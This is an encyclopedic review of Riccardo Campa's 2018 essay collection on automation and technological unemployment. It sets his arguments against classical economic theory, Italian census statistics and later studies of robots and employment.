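# Riccardo Campa's "Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?" (2018): Essays on Automation and Technological Unemployment

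## The book, its seven essays and its reception

*Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?* (2018) is a collection of seven essays on automation, work and science by Riccardo Campa, an Italian sociologist at the Jagiellonian University in Krakow. Its main subject is technological unemployment, which is unemployment caused by technical progress, usually because machines take over workers' tasks. Economists have disputed for two centuries whether such unemployment can last, and most have expected displaced workers to find other jobs. Campa, however, thinks machines can cause lasting unemployment or falling pay, and he wants governments to let automation continue while they redistribute income.

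Campa studied electronics before he turned to sociology. He is a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank on the social effects of new technology. He is also a transhumanist, meaning he hopes that science will help humans overcome biological limits such as ageing, illness and death. Although he warns about robots, he admires them and opposes banning them.

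Four of the essays contain the book's argument about work. Chapter 1 is a history of the idea of technological unemployment, chapter 5 is a study of robots and jobs in Italy, and chapters 2 and 4 deal with educated workers, possible futures and a basic income. The other three, on social robots, on machines that do science and on lucky discoveries, discuss jobs only occasionally.

### Kinds of unemployment

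In *Technological Unemployment* (2018), chapter 1 of the book, Campa begins with three kinds of unemployment that economists commonly distinguish. Frictional unemployment occurs when individuals move between jobs, as when a cook leaves one restaurant in May and starts at another in July. Structural unemployment follows the decline of an industry or occupation, such as mining in a region whose pits have closed. Cyclical unemployment comes with a general fall in economic activity, and the jobs return when activity recovers. Campa adds a fourth kind, technological unemployment, using the definition in the *Oxford Dictionary of Economics*. It covers workers whose skills become redundant when production methods change. The dictionary entry also notes that technical progress need not raise overall unemployment.

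The added category overlaps with an existing one. A typesetter who loses work when newspapers switch to computers is unemployed both because the occupation has declined and because a machine now does the job. Official statistics do not record whether a machine displaced an unemployed person, so a researcher who wants to count such people must first decide what caused their unemployment, which is the point in dispute. Campa recognizes this difficulty. He writes that the term "technological unemployment" already includes a theory, because it joins technical progress and unemployment as cause and effect.

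Campa considers it undeniable that machines have cost individuals their jobs, emptied factories and drained whole sectors, such as farming, of workers. People disagree more about whether machines cause unemployment across countries and the world economy, and about how long the losses last. In *Technological Unemployment and Policy*, a thesis at Erasmus University, Lehtonen uses "technological unemployment" only for a persistent, long-term fall in employment caused by labour-replacing innovations, since even committed optimists accept that there are short-term losses. This narrower definition is more useful for judging Campa's case, because he and most economists disagree about whether such a long-term fall occurs.

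Compensation theory is the view that a market economy replaces jobs lost to machines with new ones. Economists use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that new technology causes lasting unemployment across the economy. The term refers to the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. In *Disoccupazione tecnologica* (2017), an Italian article on Karl Marx, Campa complains that the label for years kept the question of technological unemployment out of respectable economics.

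### How the collection came together

The essays span a decade, and the oldest come last in the book. *Making Science by Serendipity* (chapter 7) appeared in March 2008 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal published by the IEET. *Pure Science and the Posthuman Future* (chapter 6) followed there in September. In February 2014 the journal published both *Technological Growth and Unemployment* (chapter 4) and the Italian study, under the title "Workers and Automata". It published *The Rise of Social Robots* (chapter 3) in 2016. Chapter 2 appeared in 2017 as *Automation, Education, Unemployment* in *Studia Paedagogica Ignatiana*, the yearbook of an education faculty in Krakow. Campa deposited chapter 1 in the International Sociological Association's repository in 2017, and *Orbis Idearum*, a history-of-ideas journal he edits, reprinted it the following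 year.

D Editore, a publisher in Rome, released the e-book on 1 January 2018 in a series that Campa edits with a committee of academics. What outside review the essays had came mostly from a single journal, and Campa is a fellow of its publisher. These ties are not evidence against the essays' claims.

Two earlier books overlap with this one. *La società degli automi* (2017), also from D Editore, is a set of Italian studies of technological unemployment and citizen's income. Campa describes it as partly on the same topic but more focused on Italy. *Humans and Automata* (2015), an English book on the social side of robotics, contains versions of chapters 4 and 5 under different titles, and some of the ideas in chapter 3 come from one of its sections. Its later parts, on the ethics of robots and on military machines, have no counterpart in the 2018 collection.

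Campa left the essays as the journals had printed them, so ideas and quotations recur. He also didn't update the evidence, which matters most for the chapters from 2014. He took the book's title from a phrase in a 2014 article by Nikhil Sonnad in the online magazine *Quartz*, after finding that other books already had every title he thought of.

### The scale in the factory

The new preface opens with Campa's memory of the 1980s, when he worked summers as a manual labourer in an Italian factory to pay for his studies. Every week, he recalls, the company "hired" a new machine and fired a few seasonal workers, who had no long-term contracts to protect them. One day a computerised scale arrived in his department, clearly meant to do his team's work. He overheard the boss saying that the company had not yet found anyone to supervise it. He skipped lunch to read the manual, then told the boss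 that he studied electronics and knew how the scale worked. He became its supervisor at sixteen. The company dismissed his friends and colleagues, and some of them did not find another job for a long time.

The story is weak evidence about an economy. It concerns one department, which Campa remembers some thirty-five years later, and it doesn't show whether the firm or its suppliers hired people elsewhere. Defenders of compensation theory would accept that a scale can replace a weighing team. The story's point about education is harder to dismiss. Reading the manual saved Campa's job because the others had not read it. He observes that if they had all read it, the factory would still have needed only one supervisor. Training can decide who gets a job without adding to the number of jobs, and Campa returns to this doubt in chapter 2, where he criticises education as a remedy for automation.

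Campa also asks the title's question about his own job. He no longer thinks that robots can't do it, and he expects that they will sooner or later be able to teach and do science, though he gives no date. He calls the book one that an author writes "hoping to be wrong".

### Social robots

Chapter 3 surveys research on machines that deal with people. Campa uses the social scientist Kate Darling's definition of a social robot as one that has a body, acts autonomously and communicates with humans on an emotional level. This includes Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, but not a welding arm. Care of the elderly is the most pressing use, because ageing populations need more carers and robots can remind people to take their medicine or help them eat and wash.

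The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2002 that owners of robot pets can benefit much from them only by systematically deluding themselves about what the pets are. Russell Blackford replied that people often indulge in a little false sentiment without ceasing to care about truth. Campa suggests making an exception for dementia care, where calming and engaging the patient comes first and an accurate picture of reality matters less.

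The engineering problems change too. Factories used to make robots safe by keeping people away from them, which is impossible when a robot's job is to lift a patient or work beside a colleague. If a robot will talk to strangers, its designers also need to know something about those people. Researchers therefore write personas, which are invented but specific users, and scenarios, which are short stories in which a persona pursues a goal. (In chapters 2 and 4 Campa uses "scenario" for the possible future of a whole society.) One team was building a robot that would find its way through a crowded city by asking pedestrians for directions. The researchers recorded the age, profession, education and language skills of selected passers-by and asked participants why they had approached particular people. They found that whether the passer-by was a local was among the factors that mattered most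 for a successful exchange.

Campa predicts from such work that engineers will need the systematic help of sociologists and psychologists. He may be right, but he also notes that researchers with an engineering background already take a sociological point of view when they write personas, and they might learn the methods themselves. The prediction is a little odd in a book about technological unemployment, because robots that create work for sociologists are a small example of what compensation theory describes. Campa does not ask here what happens to the carers whose tasks the robots take over. He also writes about the theme in a Polish article for social workers, *Roboty społeczne i praca socjalna* (2016), and in *Social Robots* (2021), where he presents the field as a bridge between the sciences and the humanities.

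### Machines that pursue knowledge

In chapter 6 Campa argues that his fellow transhumanists take too narrow a view of science, valuing it mainly as a means of fighting ageing, disease and death. He follows the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who counted disinterestedness among the norms of science. Under this norm, scientists may want money or fame, but they must put truth first when these aims conflict. The goal of this search for truth is what Campa calls The Answer, which would explain why there is something rather than nothing.

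Human brains may not be capable of it. Campa draws here on *The End of Science* (1997), for which the journalist John Horgan interviewed leading scientists. The linguist Noam Chomsky told Horgan that a rat can learn to turn left at every second fork in a maze, but could never learn to turn left at every fork whose number is prime. Chomsky thinks some mysteries are likewise permanently beyond human understanding.

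Campa replies that posthumans, meaning intelligent machines or radically altered people, might get further, and he cites scientists who thought so. Stephen Hawking suggested in a 1980 lecture that computers could surpass their makers and reach a final theory of physics on their own. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, expected machines smarter than humans to carry on science and try to understand themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw robots taking every job while humans drew an income for consuming. He imagined that their successors would pursue basic knowledge for its own sake, but he had doubts about this and thought science might continue only as a by-product of competition among machines. Edward Fredkin, a physicist and computer scientist, expected very intelligent machines to stop competing and cooperate. Campa concludes that scientists have a duty to keep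 up with the literature and also to "upgrade" themselves with memory drugs, gene therapy or brain-computer links.

Campa admits that his sample is small and may not represent transhumanists in general. It is enough for his stated purpose of showing that the love of pure knowledge has a place in the movement. But it is weak support for the preface's forecast about robot scientists, since it consists of the hopes of a few eminent men. In the preface, Campa also ties the prospect of robot scientists to machines that "wake up" and become conscious. Machines would not need to be conscious to take scientists' jobs, however, because an employer who replaces a chemist with a machine only needs it to do chemistry.

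### Serendipity and the Marxist account of automation

Chapter 7 reviews *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, a history of the word "serendipity" by Merton, whom Campa calls his master, and Elinor Barber. They finished it in 1958, but it was first published in 2002, in Italian. Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754 for discoveries made by accident and sagacity while looking for something else. Merton based an account of research on the idea. A scientist testing one hypothesis comes upon an unexpected fact that fits badly with accepted theory or with other facts. The scientist has the training to see that it bears on some general question and forms a new theory to explain it.

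Campa draws the practical lesson that no set of rules will produce discoveries on demand, but the head of a laboratory can arrange the kind of work that tends to lead to them. He also draws the philosophical conclusion that society does not fully determine what scientists find, since their own observations so often surprise them.

Orthodox Marxists, as Merton and Barber describe them, regard inventions as products of economic necessity. On this account, the ancients had little reason to automate because slaves made labour cheap, whereas capitalists turn to machines because they have no slaves. In the preface, Campa accepts that this is partly true but calls it an oversimplification, because so many inventions depend on chance. His counterexample is Heron of Alexandria, who, along with other engineers of that city, designed and built automata in a slave society.

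The example of Heron's machines refutes less than Campa suggests. It shows that people can invent things their economy does not need, but not that an economy will adopt such inventions without a need. Heron's best-known devices, such as self-opening temple doors and a mechanical theatre, saved hardly any labour. A Marxist could accept that invention does not depend on necessity and still argue that adoption does, and adoption is what matters for employment. Campa also applies serendipity to the future, suggesting that conscious artificial intelligence might arise as an accident of research, whether or not society has any use for it. If chance plays so large a part, forecasts of automation, including Campa's own, become less secure, whether they predict more automation or less.

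### Reception

The book drew little public notice. The IEET called the collection by Campa, one of its fellows, "very timely" in a one-sentence announcement on 12 January, *A new book by Riccardo Campa on robots and technological unemployment* (2018). The Kurzweil Library, a website named after the futurist Ray Kurzweil, listed the book on 24 January with only the publisher's description. Bookforum, an American book-review magazine, had earlier put chapter 1, which was published separately, at the top of a round-up of links, also without comment. No review of the book in English or Italian seems to have appeared.

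The Italian volume apparently did better. Campa writes that it quickly became a bestseller in Italy, and that the publisher would probably have hesitated over a second book, in English, without its readers' response. He gives no sales figures. Among academic readers, Lehtonen cites the 2017 version of chapter 1, but only to describe the debate as being about whether technological progress causes unemployment on a problematic scale.

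## Do displaced workers find new jobs? Campa's case against the economists

Campa (2018), in *Technological Unemployment. A Brief History of an Idea*, concedes that rising productivity has not so far produced permanent mass unemployment across the world. Farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, and the workers who left farming moved into factories and later into services. Campa disagrees with most economists about why this happened and whether it will continue.

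### How lost jobs might come back

If a firm buys a machine like the scale in Campa's preface and dismisses its weighing team, the workers have several routes to new jobs, according to compensation theory. Scale makers hire people to build the machines. The firm's costs fall, and if competition forces it to cut its prices, customers buy more of its product or have money left for other things, which also takes workers to produce. If the firm keeps its prices up, it earns a larger profit, which the owners spend or invest. If the dismissed workers still have no jobs, they compete for work and drive wages down until other employers find it worthwhile to hire them.

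*New Technologies and Employment* (Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, 2026), a review of the field, sets out the conditions for each route. Lower costs lead to lower prices only where firms compete, and lower prices create many jobs only if customers buy much more in response. Profits create jobs only if the owners spend them promptly on things that need labour. A pessimistic firm may keep the money or buy more machines. Lower wages help only if employers can easily replace machines with people. They also leave workers with less to spend, so employers may expect poor sales and hire nobody.

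The time it takes to find a new job also matters, because firms keep introducing new machines. If each displaced worker takes a year to find a job, some people will always be out of work because of machines. Karl Marx, who gave compensation theory its name, had made a similar point. When the theory's defenders told workers that their suffering was temporary and that machinery took over an industry only gradually, Marx replied that these two consolations cancel each other out.

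### Ricardo's machine

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first believed that machinery benefited every class. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that he no longer believed this was true of labourers.

Ricardo imagines a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities with a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays for labour. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessities. Including the old buildings and tools, the capitalist now owns £22,000, the original capital plus the usual profit. But after taking £2,000 to live on, the capitalist has only £5,500 of goods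 left to employ labour, 58 per cent less than the original £13,000. The workers whom the missing £7,500 used to support are redundant.

The capitalist is as rich as before, so he has no reason to regret the machine. The example assumes that the stock of food and necessaries limits how many people a capitalist can employ, and it describes a single, sudden switch to machinery. Ricardo wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and absorb newly saved capital, and he opposed discouraging them. But he had shown that a profitable machine can reduce the demand for labour, so later defenders of compensation theory had to explain what would restore it.

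### Wicksell's wages

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had trained as a mathematician, answered that wages would restore it. He considers B acres of land and A labourers, with an old and a new method of farming. On the m acres under the old method, x labourers work each acre and produce f(x). On the n acres under the new method, y labourers work each acre and produce φ(y). Total output is m f(x) + n φ(y), where m + n = B and mx + ny = A. It reaches its maximum when two conditions hold:

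f′(x) = φ′(y)

f(x) − x f′(x) = φ(y) − y φ′(y)

The first equation means that one more labourer would add the same amount to output under either method. If the amounts differed, moving a labourer to the land where he would add more would raise total output. Competing employers pay what the last labourer adds, so the wage is the same everywhere. The second equation means that an acre earns the same rent under both methods, so no landowner gains by switching.

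A small example shows why wages fall. Suppose 100 labourers work ten acres, ten to an acre. Five of the acres then switch to a method that needs only six labourers each, or 30 in all. The other 70 must find work on the remaining five acres, 14 to an acre. Each extra labourer on an acre adds less than the one before, so the fourteenth adds less than the tenth, and everyone's wage drops to that lower amount. Nobody is unemployed and total output rises, but the landowners' income rises by more than output does because wages have fallen.

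Wicksell attached a condition to this result. Wages fall if an acre produces less under the new method than under the old one. Subtracting one rent from the other gives φ(y) − f(x) = w(y − x), where w is the wage, so an acre that produces less also employs fewer people. By the same equation, if the new method produces more per acre, it also employs more labourers per acre, and the wage rises. Machinery can therefore raise or lower wages, which matters for Campa's argument later.

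Many economists thought Wicksell's analysis settled the matter. Campa thinks it shifted the blame for lasting unemployment to workers who refuse low pay or governments that set a minimum wage, since on that analysis flexible wages always restore full employment.

### Shorter hours, migration and public jobs

Campa first objects that the market had help in absorbing displaced workers. Unions and socialist parties won pensions, paid holidays and a working week about half as long as in the nineteenth century, so employers had to hire more people. Workers emigrated from countries that could not employ everyone. Governments placed contracts, nationalised companies, fought wars and created public jobs, some of which Campa considers a disguised dole.

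All of this happened, but Campa does not estimate how much each part contributed. Some of it also fits compensation theory quite well, since emigrants who find work in another country with modern machines usually find it in a market economy.

In 1986 Rodney Mabry and Arthur Sharplin wrote a paper to calm American fears about industrial robots. They too expected shorter days, shorter weeks and fewer earners in each family, but they saw these as choices people make as they grow richer, so any long-run fall in work would be voluntary. Campa sees them as concessions that workers won by fighting. Both are probably partly right, since higher productivity made a shorter week affordable, and unions and laws helped determine how much of the gain workers took as free time. Campa is less fair to them on short-run unemployment. He says they blamed public policy, but they blamed a lack of competition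 in labour and product markets, which private monopolies can also cause.

Campa also cites John Maynard Keynes in support, who in 1930 called technological unemployment a "new disease" but a temporary one. Campa reads Keynes as expecting reforms to bring a fifteen-hour week at unchanged pay within a few decades, as a way out of the slump. But Keynes's essay has no plan for curing unemployment by cutting hours. He expected the fifteen-hour week around 2030, in a rich society that would have to share out what little work remained. Within his own lifetime, he thought farming, mining and manufacturing might come to need only a quarter of the usual effort.

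Campa remarks in chapter 4 that working hours are no longer falling, which allows a rough test of the objection. If shorter hours had been the main thing keeping people employed, unemployment should have climbed once the decline stopped. According to Brookings' *For the last time robots do not cause unemployment*, American unemployment in 2007 was no higher than 5 per cent, even counting people who had given up looking for work. But Americans were also retiring earlier and had more leisure than in 1964, so they were still sharing work to some extent.

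### Two centuries of experience

In December 2003 the economist Alex Tabarrok complained about people who call unemployment the dark side of productivity growth. If new technology destroyed jobs, he wrote, we would all be out of work, because productivity has been rising for two centuries. Campa replies that this argument is inductive. Past experience gives the conclusion some support, but a catastrophe that has not happened yet can still happen.

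Campa is right about that, but his reply leaves lasting unemployment possible without making it any more probable. Two centuries of evidence already count against the general claim that new technology destroys more jobs than it creates, so Tabarrok doesn't need induction to dispute it. He needs induction only to predict the future, as does anyone who expects automation to continue.

Tabarrok overreaches a little in the other direction. *Productivity and unemployment* (2003), a blog post that quotes him at more length, includes his claim that even in the short run there is "no necessary connection" between the two, but a connection can be common without being necessary. Adolph Lowe, a German economist whom Campa quotes, asked a better question in 1976. He assumed that labour-saving inventions eliminate jobs at first and that the economy can replace them given enough time. His question was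 whether a free market has any mechanism that reliably does so quickly.

To predict technological unemployment, and not just call it possible, Campa needs a reason to expect a break with the past. In *Workers and Automata*, Campa (2014) argues that globalisation prevents any one country from cutting working hours by itself, and that artificial intelligence changes the nature of automation. The first point concerns a remedy for unemployment and does not show that jobs will disappear. His case therefore depends mainly on artificial intelligence, and even there he allows that new jobs "that we cannot even imagine" may dissolve the problem.

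### Machines that make machines

Campa takes his main argument about the new machines from Luciano Gallino, an Italian sociologist of work. In the past, some workers displaced by machines could find jobs making machines. Gallino observed that factories now automate this work too, and he called this recursive automation. If robots build robots, the machine industry will not absorb many people.

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz agree that this route is weak, for a reason that would hold even without recursive automation. A firm buys a machine to save money, so the labour that goes into making the machine has to cost less than the labour it replaces. They add that firms often buy a machine to replace an old one, in which case the purchase doesn't offset any job losses. But when Vivarelli tested the mechanisms on Italian and American data for 1960 to 1988, lower prices did more than machine-building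 or any other mechanism to limit job losses in both countries. Gallino thought that lower prices stop helping once markets can no longer expand. That may well be true of a single product such as washing machines, but it is harder to believe of everything people might buy.

The economist D'Orlando, who cites Campa's history of the debate, makes a much stronger argument. If robots could do every job and cost less than people, lower prices would still raise demand, profits would still fund investment and inventors would still create new products, but firms would fill all the new orders with more robots. They would hire people again only if wages fell far enough to compete with the cost of a robot, perhaps below what a person needs to live on.

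D'Orlando thinks standard economic models handle this case badly. Most assume that the labour market clears, meaning that the wage adjusts until everyone who wants a job at that wage has one. Involuntary unemployment is then impossible whatever machines can do, and they can harm workers only by lowering their wages or their share of income. Most of the models also lack a subsistence minimum for wages. He would go back to the classical economists, who started from social classes and a subsistence wage. His criticism seems right even if mass unemployment never arrives, because a model that assumes there is no involuntary unemployment cannot be evidence that machines won't cause it.

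D'Orlando's treatment of evidence is less convincing. In *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI*, a working paper he presented in 2024, he calls data on earlier machines irrelevant because none of those machines could replace people entirely. He doesn't predict that AI will do so, and he accepts that it had not yet had a massive effect on employment. But firms would presumably reach full replacement in stages. While machines do most of a job and people do the rest, past experience of partial automation is still evidence about the demand for those people. D'Orlando can, however, point to programs that write and make pictures, which were not in general use when Campa published his 2014 essays and which make it easier to take wide replacement seriously.

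### The technological paradox

Campa closes his history with a dilemma. If a government sets a minimum wage, employers will not rehire everyone whom machines displace, and the result is technological unemployment. If it lets wages fall, people find work at lower pay, which he calls technological impoverishment. He calls the dilemma the "technological paradox" because it arises while technology could be making everybody better off.

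The dilemma is a fair reading of the wage mechanism, but Wicksell's own condition weakens it, because wages need not fall when the new method is productive enough. The dilemma also leaves out other ways for displaced workers to find jobs. They can do so without taking a pay cut if cheaper goods raise demand, or if a new product such as the car creates an industry. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz note that even Marx accepted that new products create employment. They also describe a study by Simonetti and colleagues of the United States, Italy, France and Japan between 1965 and 1993. In Italy and France, wages rose along with productivity until the mid-1980s, and the extra income helped to replace lost jobs, which is neither of the two outcomes Campa allows.

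The same study also partly supports Campa, since it found that falling wages helped restore employment in the flexible American labour market. His own evidence also comes from the United States, where the median man in a full-time, year-round job earned $53,294 in 1973 and $50,383 in 2014, both in 2014 dollars. His pay fell by about 5 per cent over four decades in which output per worker rose a great deal.

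These figures cannot show that machines were responsible. Imports, weaker unions and the rising cost of health insurance, which employers pay in place of wages, also held down men's pay in those years. The choice of dates matters too, because 1973 was a very good year for men's earnings and 2014 came soon after a deep recession. Brookings finds that the median working-age man's earnings rose by about a third between 1964 and 2007, mostly in the 1960s. Median household income rose by about 75 per cent over the same period, and women's median earnings more than doubled after 1969. Both sets of figures fit a long stagnation in the typical American man's pay, which is a serious problem but falls well short of a general impoverishment of workers by machines.

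### What economists have measured

The best reply to Campa is that jobs return mainly through cheaper goods and new products, which his objections barely address. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz support this only in part. They conclude that theory cannot settle the question, because every mechanism for restoring jobs can fail, and that the evidence is also inconclusive. On average, recent studies find that innovation goes with higher employment, especially where firms do research or launch new products. New production methods are more likely to eliminate jobs.

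Two of the studies they review bear directly on Campa's claim. Feldmann compared 21 industrial countries from 1985 to 2009 and found that technological change tends to raise unemployment, but the effect does not persist in the long term. Autor and Salomons examined 19 countries from 1970 to 2007 and found that industries that became more productive employed fewer people, but growth in the industries that bought from them and higher demand elsewhere made up for the loss. Both results support the economists' view of the long run, though Feldmann's also supports Campa's insistence that displaced workers need help in the meantime.

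Studies of robots can mislead if they look only at the firms that buy them. Many of these firms hire more people, as Acemoglu and colleagues found among French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. But the growing French firms were taking business from competitors, and employment in the industry as a whole fell.

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz conclude that robots reduce employment at the level of industries and whole economies. This conclusion seems stronger than the studies they cite can support. Robots displaced low-wage workers in the United States, but in Germany new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing between 1994 and 2014. A study of 17 countries found no significant fall in total employment, although the share of work done by low-skilled workers fell.

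The results for artificial intelligence conflict. American local labour markets more exposed to AI lost jobs between 2000 and 2020, while European occupations more exposed to it gained employment share between 2011 and 2019. Nearly all of these data predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The exception in the review is a study of the online platform Upwork by Hui and colleagues, which found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost work soon after generative AI arrived.

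## The Italian case: robots, factory jobs and total employment

In chapter 5, Campa tests his view against Italian statistics and concludes that automation is at least a contributory cause of unemployment in Italy. Italy suits the question because it is one of the seven large industrial economies in the G7, uses many robots, and had the highest youth unemployment in the group. By automation he means computers as well as robots, though most of his figures concern manufacturing.

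### Workers and robots

Campa takes his job figures from the industrial censuses that Istat, Italy's statistics office, conducts every ten years. The first two rows below come from Florio, Lucchetti and Quaglia's reworking of the census returns in *Grandi e piccole imprese nel Centro-Nord e nel Mezzogiorno* (1998). The last two come from Istat's *9° Censimento dell'industria e dei servizi e Censimento delle istituzioni non profit* (2013).

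| Census | Workers in manufacturing | All workers in the census |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5,784,239 | 16,883,286 |
| 1991 | 5,227,549 | 17,976,421 |
| 2001 | 4,810,674 | 19,410,556 |
| 2011 | 3,891,983 | 19,945,742 |

The two sources count somewhat differently, so the change between 1991 and 2001 is approximate. Still, manufacturing employment clearly grew from 1951 to 1981 and has fallen since, most steeply in the last decade of the series.

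Campa writes that Italy lost about a million blue-collar workers between 2001 and 2011. The census figure is 918,691, and it includes office staff and the self-employed. The number of manufacturing firms fell by 105,088, so some of the people counted in the loss were probably craftsmen who had closed their own workshops.

Campa takes his robot count from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose 2004 report counted just over 50,000 robots in Italy. He says this put Italy second in Europe and fourth in the world for robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 workers in industry. But the title of the report he cites describes Italy as the world's fourth "largest user", which sounds like a ranking by number of machines, and a country can rank high on that list simply because it has a lot of industry.

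Italy had a high density of robots. Campa quotes a newspaper figure of over 100 per 10,000 workers, and the census roughly confirms it, since 50,000 robots among 4.8 million manufacturing workers is 104 per 10,000. But density is an awkward measure for his purpose, because it rises when the number of workers falls, even if no robots are added. With the 3.9 million workers of 2011, the same 50,000 robots would give a density of 128.

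### From robots to unemployment

Campa infers that computers and robots displaced Italian factory workers in the 1980s and 1990s. Industrial output rose in those decades while factory employment fell, so each worker was producing more, and computers and robots were spreading through the factories at the same time. He argues that the machine industry did not absorb the displaced workers, partly because of recursive automation, and that services can automate too, so some people remain without work.

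Campa warns that a correlation does not prove a cause, and he presents the figures as a starting point. A few pages later he claims much more boldly that "all empirical evidence" shows that technological unemployment is more than a hypothesis.

If output rises by 10 per cent and employment falls by 10 per cent, output per worker rises by about 22 per cent (1.10 divided by 0.90 is about 1.22). Robots may have caused the rise, but a manufacturer can also raise output per worker by closing its least efficient plant or by importing parts it used to make.

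Outsourcing can produce the same pattern. Istat does not count cleaners, guards and agency staff as employees of the factory where they work if another company employs them. If a factory hands its cleaning to a contractor, manufacturing loses jobs and services gain them, although the same people may be doing the same work. Firms that look after buildings and grounds gained about 105,000 workers between 2001 and 2011, and employment agencies gained 41,500. The census does not show how many of these people worked in factories.

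The output figures also give Campa's argument its weakest support after 2001, when nearly half of the fall in manufacturing employment since 1981 occurred. His series, from a study by Menghini and Travaglia, covers the 1980s and 1990s, and he notes that output fell too between 2008 and 2010. Job losses caused by a collapse in orders need not involve automation.

Campa's argument about the machine industry is better supported. Between 2001 and 2011, firms making machinery gained 6,150 workers, but makers of computers and electronics lost 27,184, and firms repairing computers and household goods lost 14,675. He could also have cited the firms that repair, maintain and install industrial machinery, since people expect machines to create this kind of work. These firms lost 170,419 workers, just over half their total, though a change in how Istat classified firms may explain part of the fall.

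These are net changes, so they can't show how many former factory workers took jobs that others had left. Some technical work also takes place outside factories. Architecture, engineering and testing firms gained 122,000 workers over the decade, and software and computer consultancy gained almost 10,000. Still, Campa is right that jobs building machines did not replace the jobs Italian manufacturing lost.

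### Which factories lost workers

The pattern of job losses across industries suggests that robots were not the main cause of the decline in Italian manufacturing employment. Campa describes car making as the stronghold of robots. Fiat installed Robogate, a system of robot cells for welding car bodies, in 1978, and other car makers later adopted it. Yet employment in firms making cars, trailers and their parts fell by only 1,184, or 0.7 per cent, between 2001 and 2011. Textiles, clothing and leather, where low-wage countries compete strongly, lost 281,820 workers, nearly a third of the total manufacturing decline.

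The comparison isn't conclusive, because car makers may have cut most of their welding and painting jobs before 2001. The 2011 figure may also include car workers who were at home, since Istat counts people as employed while they are on the Cassa Integrazione, a public fund that pays workers during temporary lay-offs. Still, the pattern is evidence against robots being the main cause of the decade's job losses.

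The evidence from the 1980s looks more favourable to Campa. Florio and colleagues show that employment in manufacturing plants with 500 or more workers fell by about 462,000 between 1981 and 1991, while employment in plants with fewer than 50 rose by about 191,000. Large plants were the most likely to buy robots at the time, but also the most likely to subcontract work to small suppliers, so automation and subcontracting could both explain the shift.

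### Work outside the factory

To show that lost factory jobs caused unemployment, Campa has to show that the rest of the economy did not make up for them. The census he uses makes this difficult. According to Istat's companion summary, *La struttura del sistema produttivo italiano al 2011* (2013), trade, hotels and restaurants gained about 723,000 workers between 2001 and 2011, and business services gained 615,000. Total employment in firms, public bodies and non-profit organisations rose by 535,186. Firms added workers steadily until 2008 and began to lose them in 2009, which suggests that the financial crisis caused the losses more than any change in robots did.

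Campa acknowledges that total employment rose, but Gallino offers him a partial answer. In 1998 Gallino observed that over thirty years Italy's national product had doubled, while the number of workers had grown by only 400,000 and the population by more than six million. That is a poor record of job creation, but population is a crude comparison because it includes children and pensioners. The slow growth in jobs probably also reflects the decline of farming, which the industrial censuses largely leave out.

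The new jobs may also have been worse than the old ones. Restaurants and bars alone gained 357,000 workers, and in a head count a waiter who works weekends counts the same as a full-time machinist. If many displaced workers took such jobs, the census figures would be consistent with the falling pay that Campa calls technological impoverishment. But he gives no Italian wage figures, so chapter 5 cannot establish that pay fell.

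Campa also cites an International Monetary Fund finding that Italy's growth over the decade to 2013 was −0.1 per cent overall, but he does not discuss the difficulty this creates for his argument. More people were at work in 2011 than in 2001 and the economy had barely grown, so output per worker across the country can't have risen much. If machines had been replacing labour on a large scale, it should have risen substantially. Weak demand is a simpler explanation of Italian unemployment in those years.

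Other countries with many robots do not support a link between robots and unemployment either. Campa quotes a figure of 350,000 robots for Japan, which is seven times Italy's number for about twice the population, but Japan's unemployment rate was lower than Italy's throughout the 2000s. In Germany, unemployment fell steeply after 2005 while factories kept installing robots. Comparisons of whole countries are rough, because labour laws, wages and demand also differ, but Campa's case for Italy relies on the same kind of comparison over time.

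### Studies that isolate robots

Economists have since tried to separate robots from the other causes, usually by comparing places. Because few countries record where each robot stands, the researchers estimate how exposed each area is:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the area's workers in the industry × new robots per worker in that industry)

Suppose car makers across Italy add ten robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any. An area with 20 per cent of its workers in car making has an exposure of two robots per 1,000 workers, and an area with 5 per cent has an exposure of 0.5 robots per 1,000. If robots destroy jobs, employment should grow more slowly in the first area than in the second, after the researchers account for other differences between them.

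Economists applied this approach to Italy's 686 local labour systems, areas within which most people both live and work, for the years 1991 to 2011. They examined robots, investment in computing and competition from low-cost countries. They found that robots had no negative effect on local employment. Areas more exposed to robots tended to gain jobs overall, mainly in services, and there was some sign that computing investment also raised employment. The most robust result was that trade with low-cost countries reduced local employment. The study is the most direct challenge to Campa's chapter because it covers nearly the same years and uses the same censuses.

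*Robots and employment evidence from Italy* (2020), a Bank of Italy paper by Dottori, adds evidence on the careers of individual workers. It opens with a European survey in which more than 70 per cent of respondents agreed that robots and artificial intelligence steal people's jobs. Dottori used administrative records as well as local data, from the early 1990s to 2016. According to *Robots versus jobs?*, a summary from the tyre maker Pirelli's foundation, Fondazione Pirelli, robots had no statistically significant negative effect on total local employment. They also did not significantly reduce the average employment or wages of people already working in manufacturing.

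Dottori did find that robots may have raised the share of new workers who started in services instead of industry. A firm that buys a robot can keep its current staff and not replace those who retire, which leaves fewer openings for new applicants. Of the later evidence, this finding best supports Campa, who was particularly worried about the young. But these new workers still found jobs, and whether their pay was lower is a separate question.

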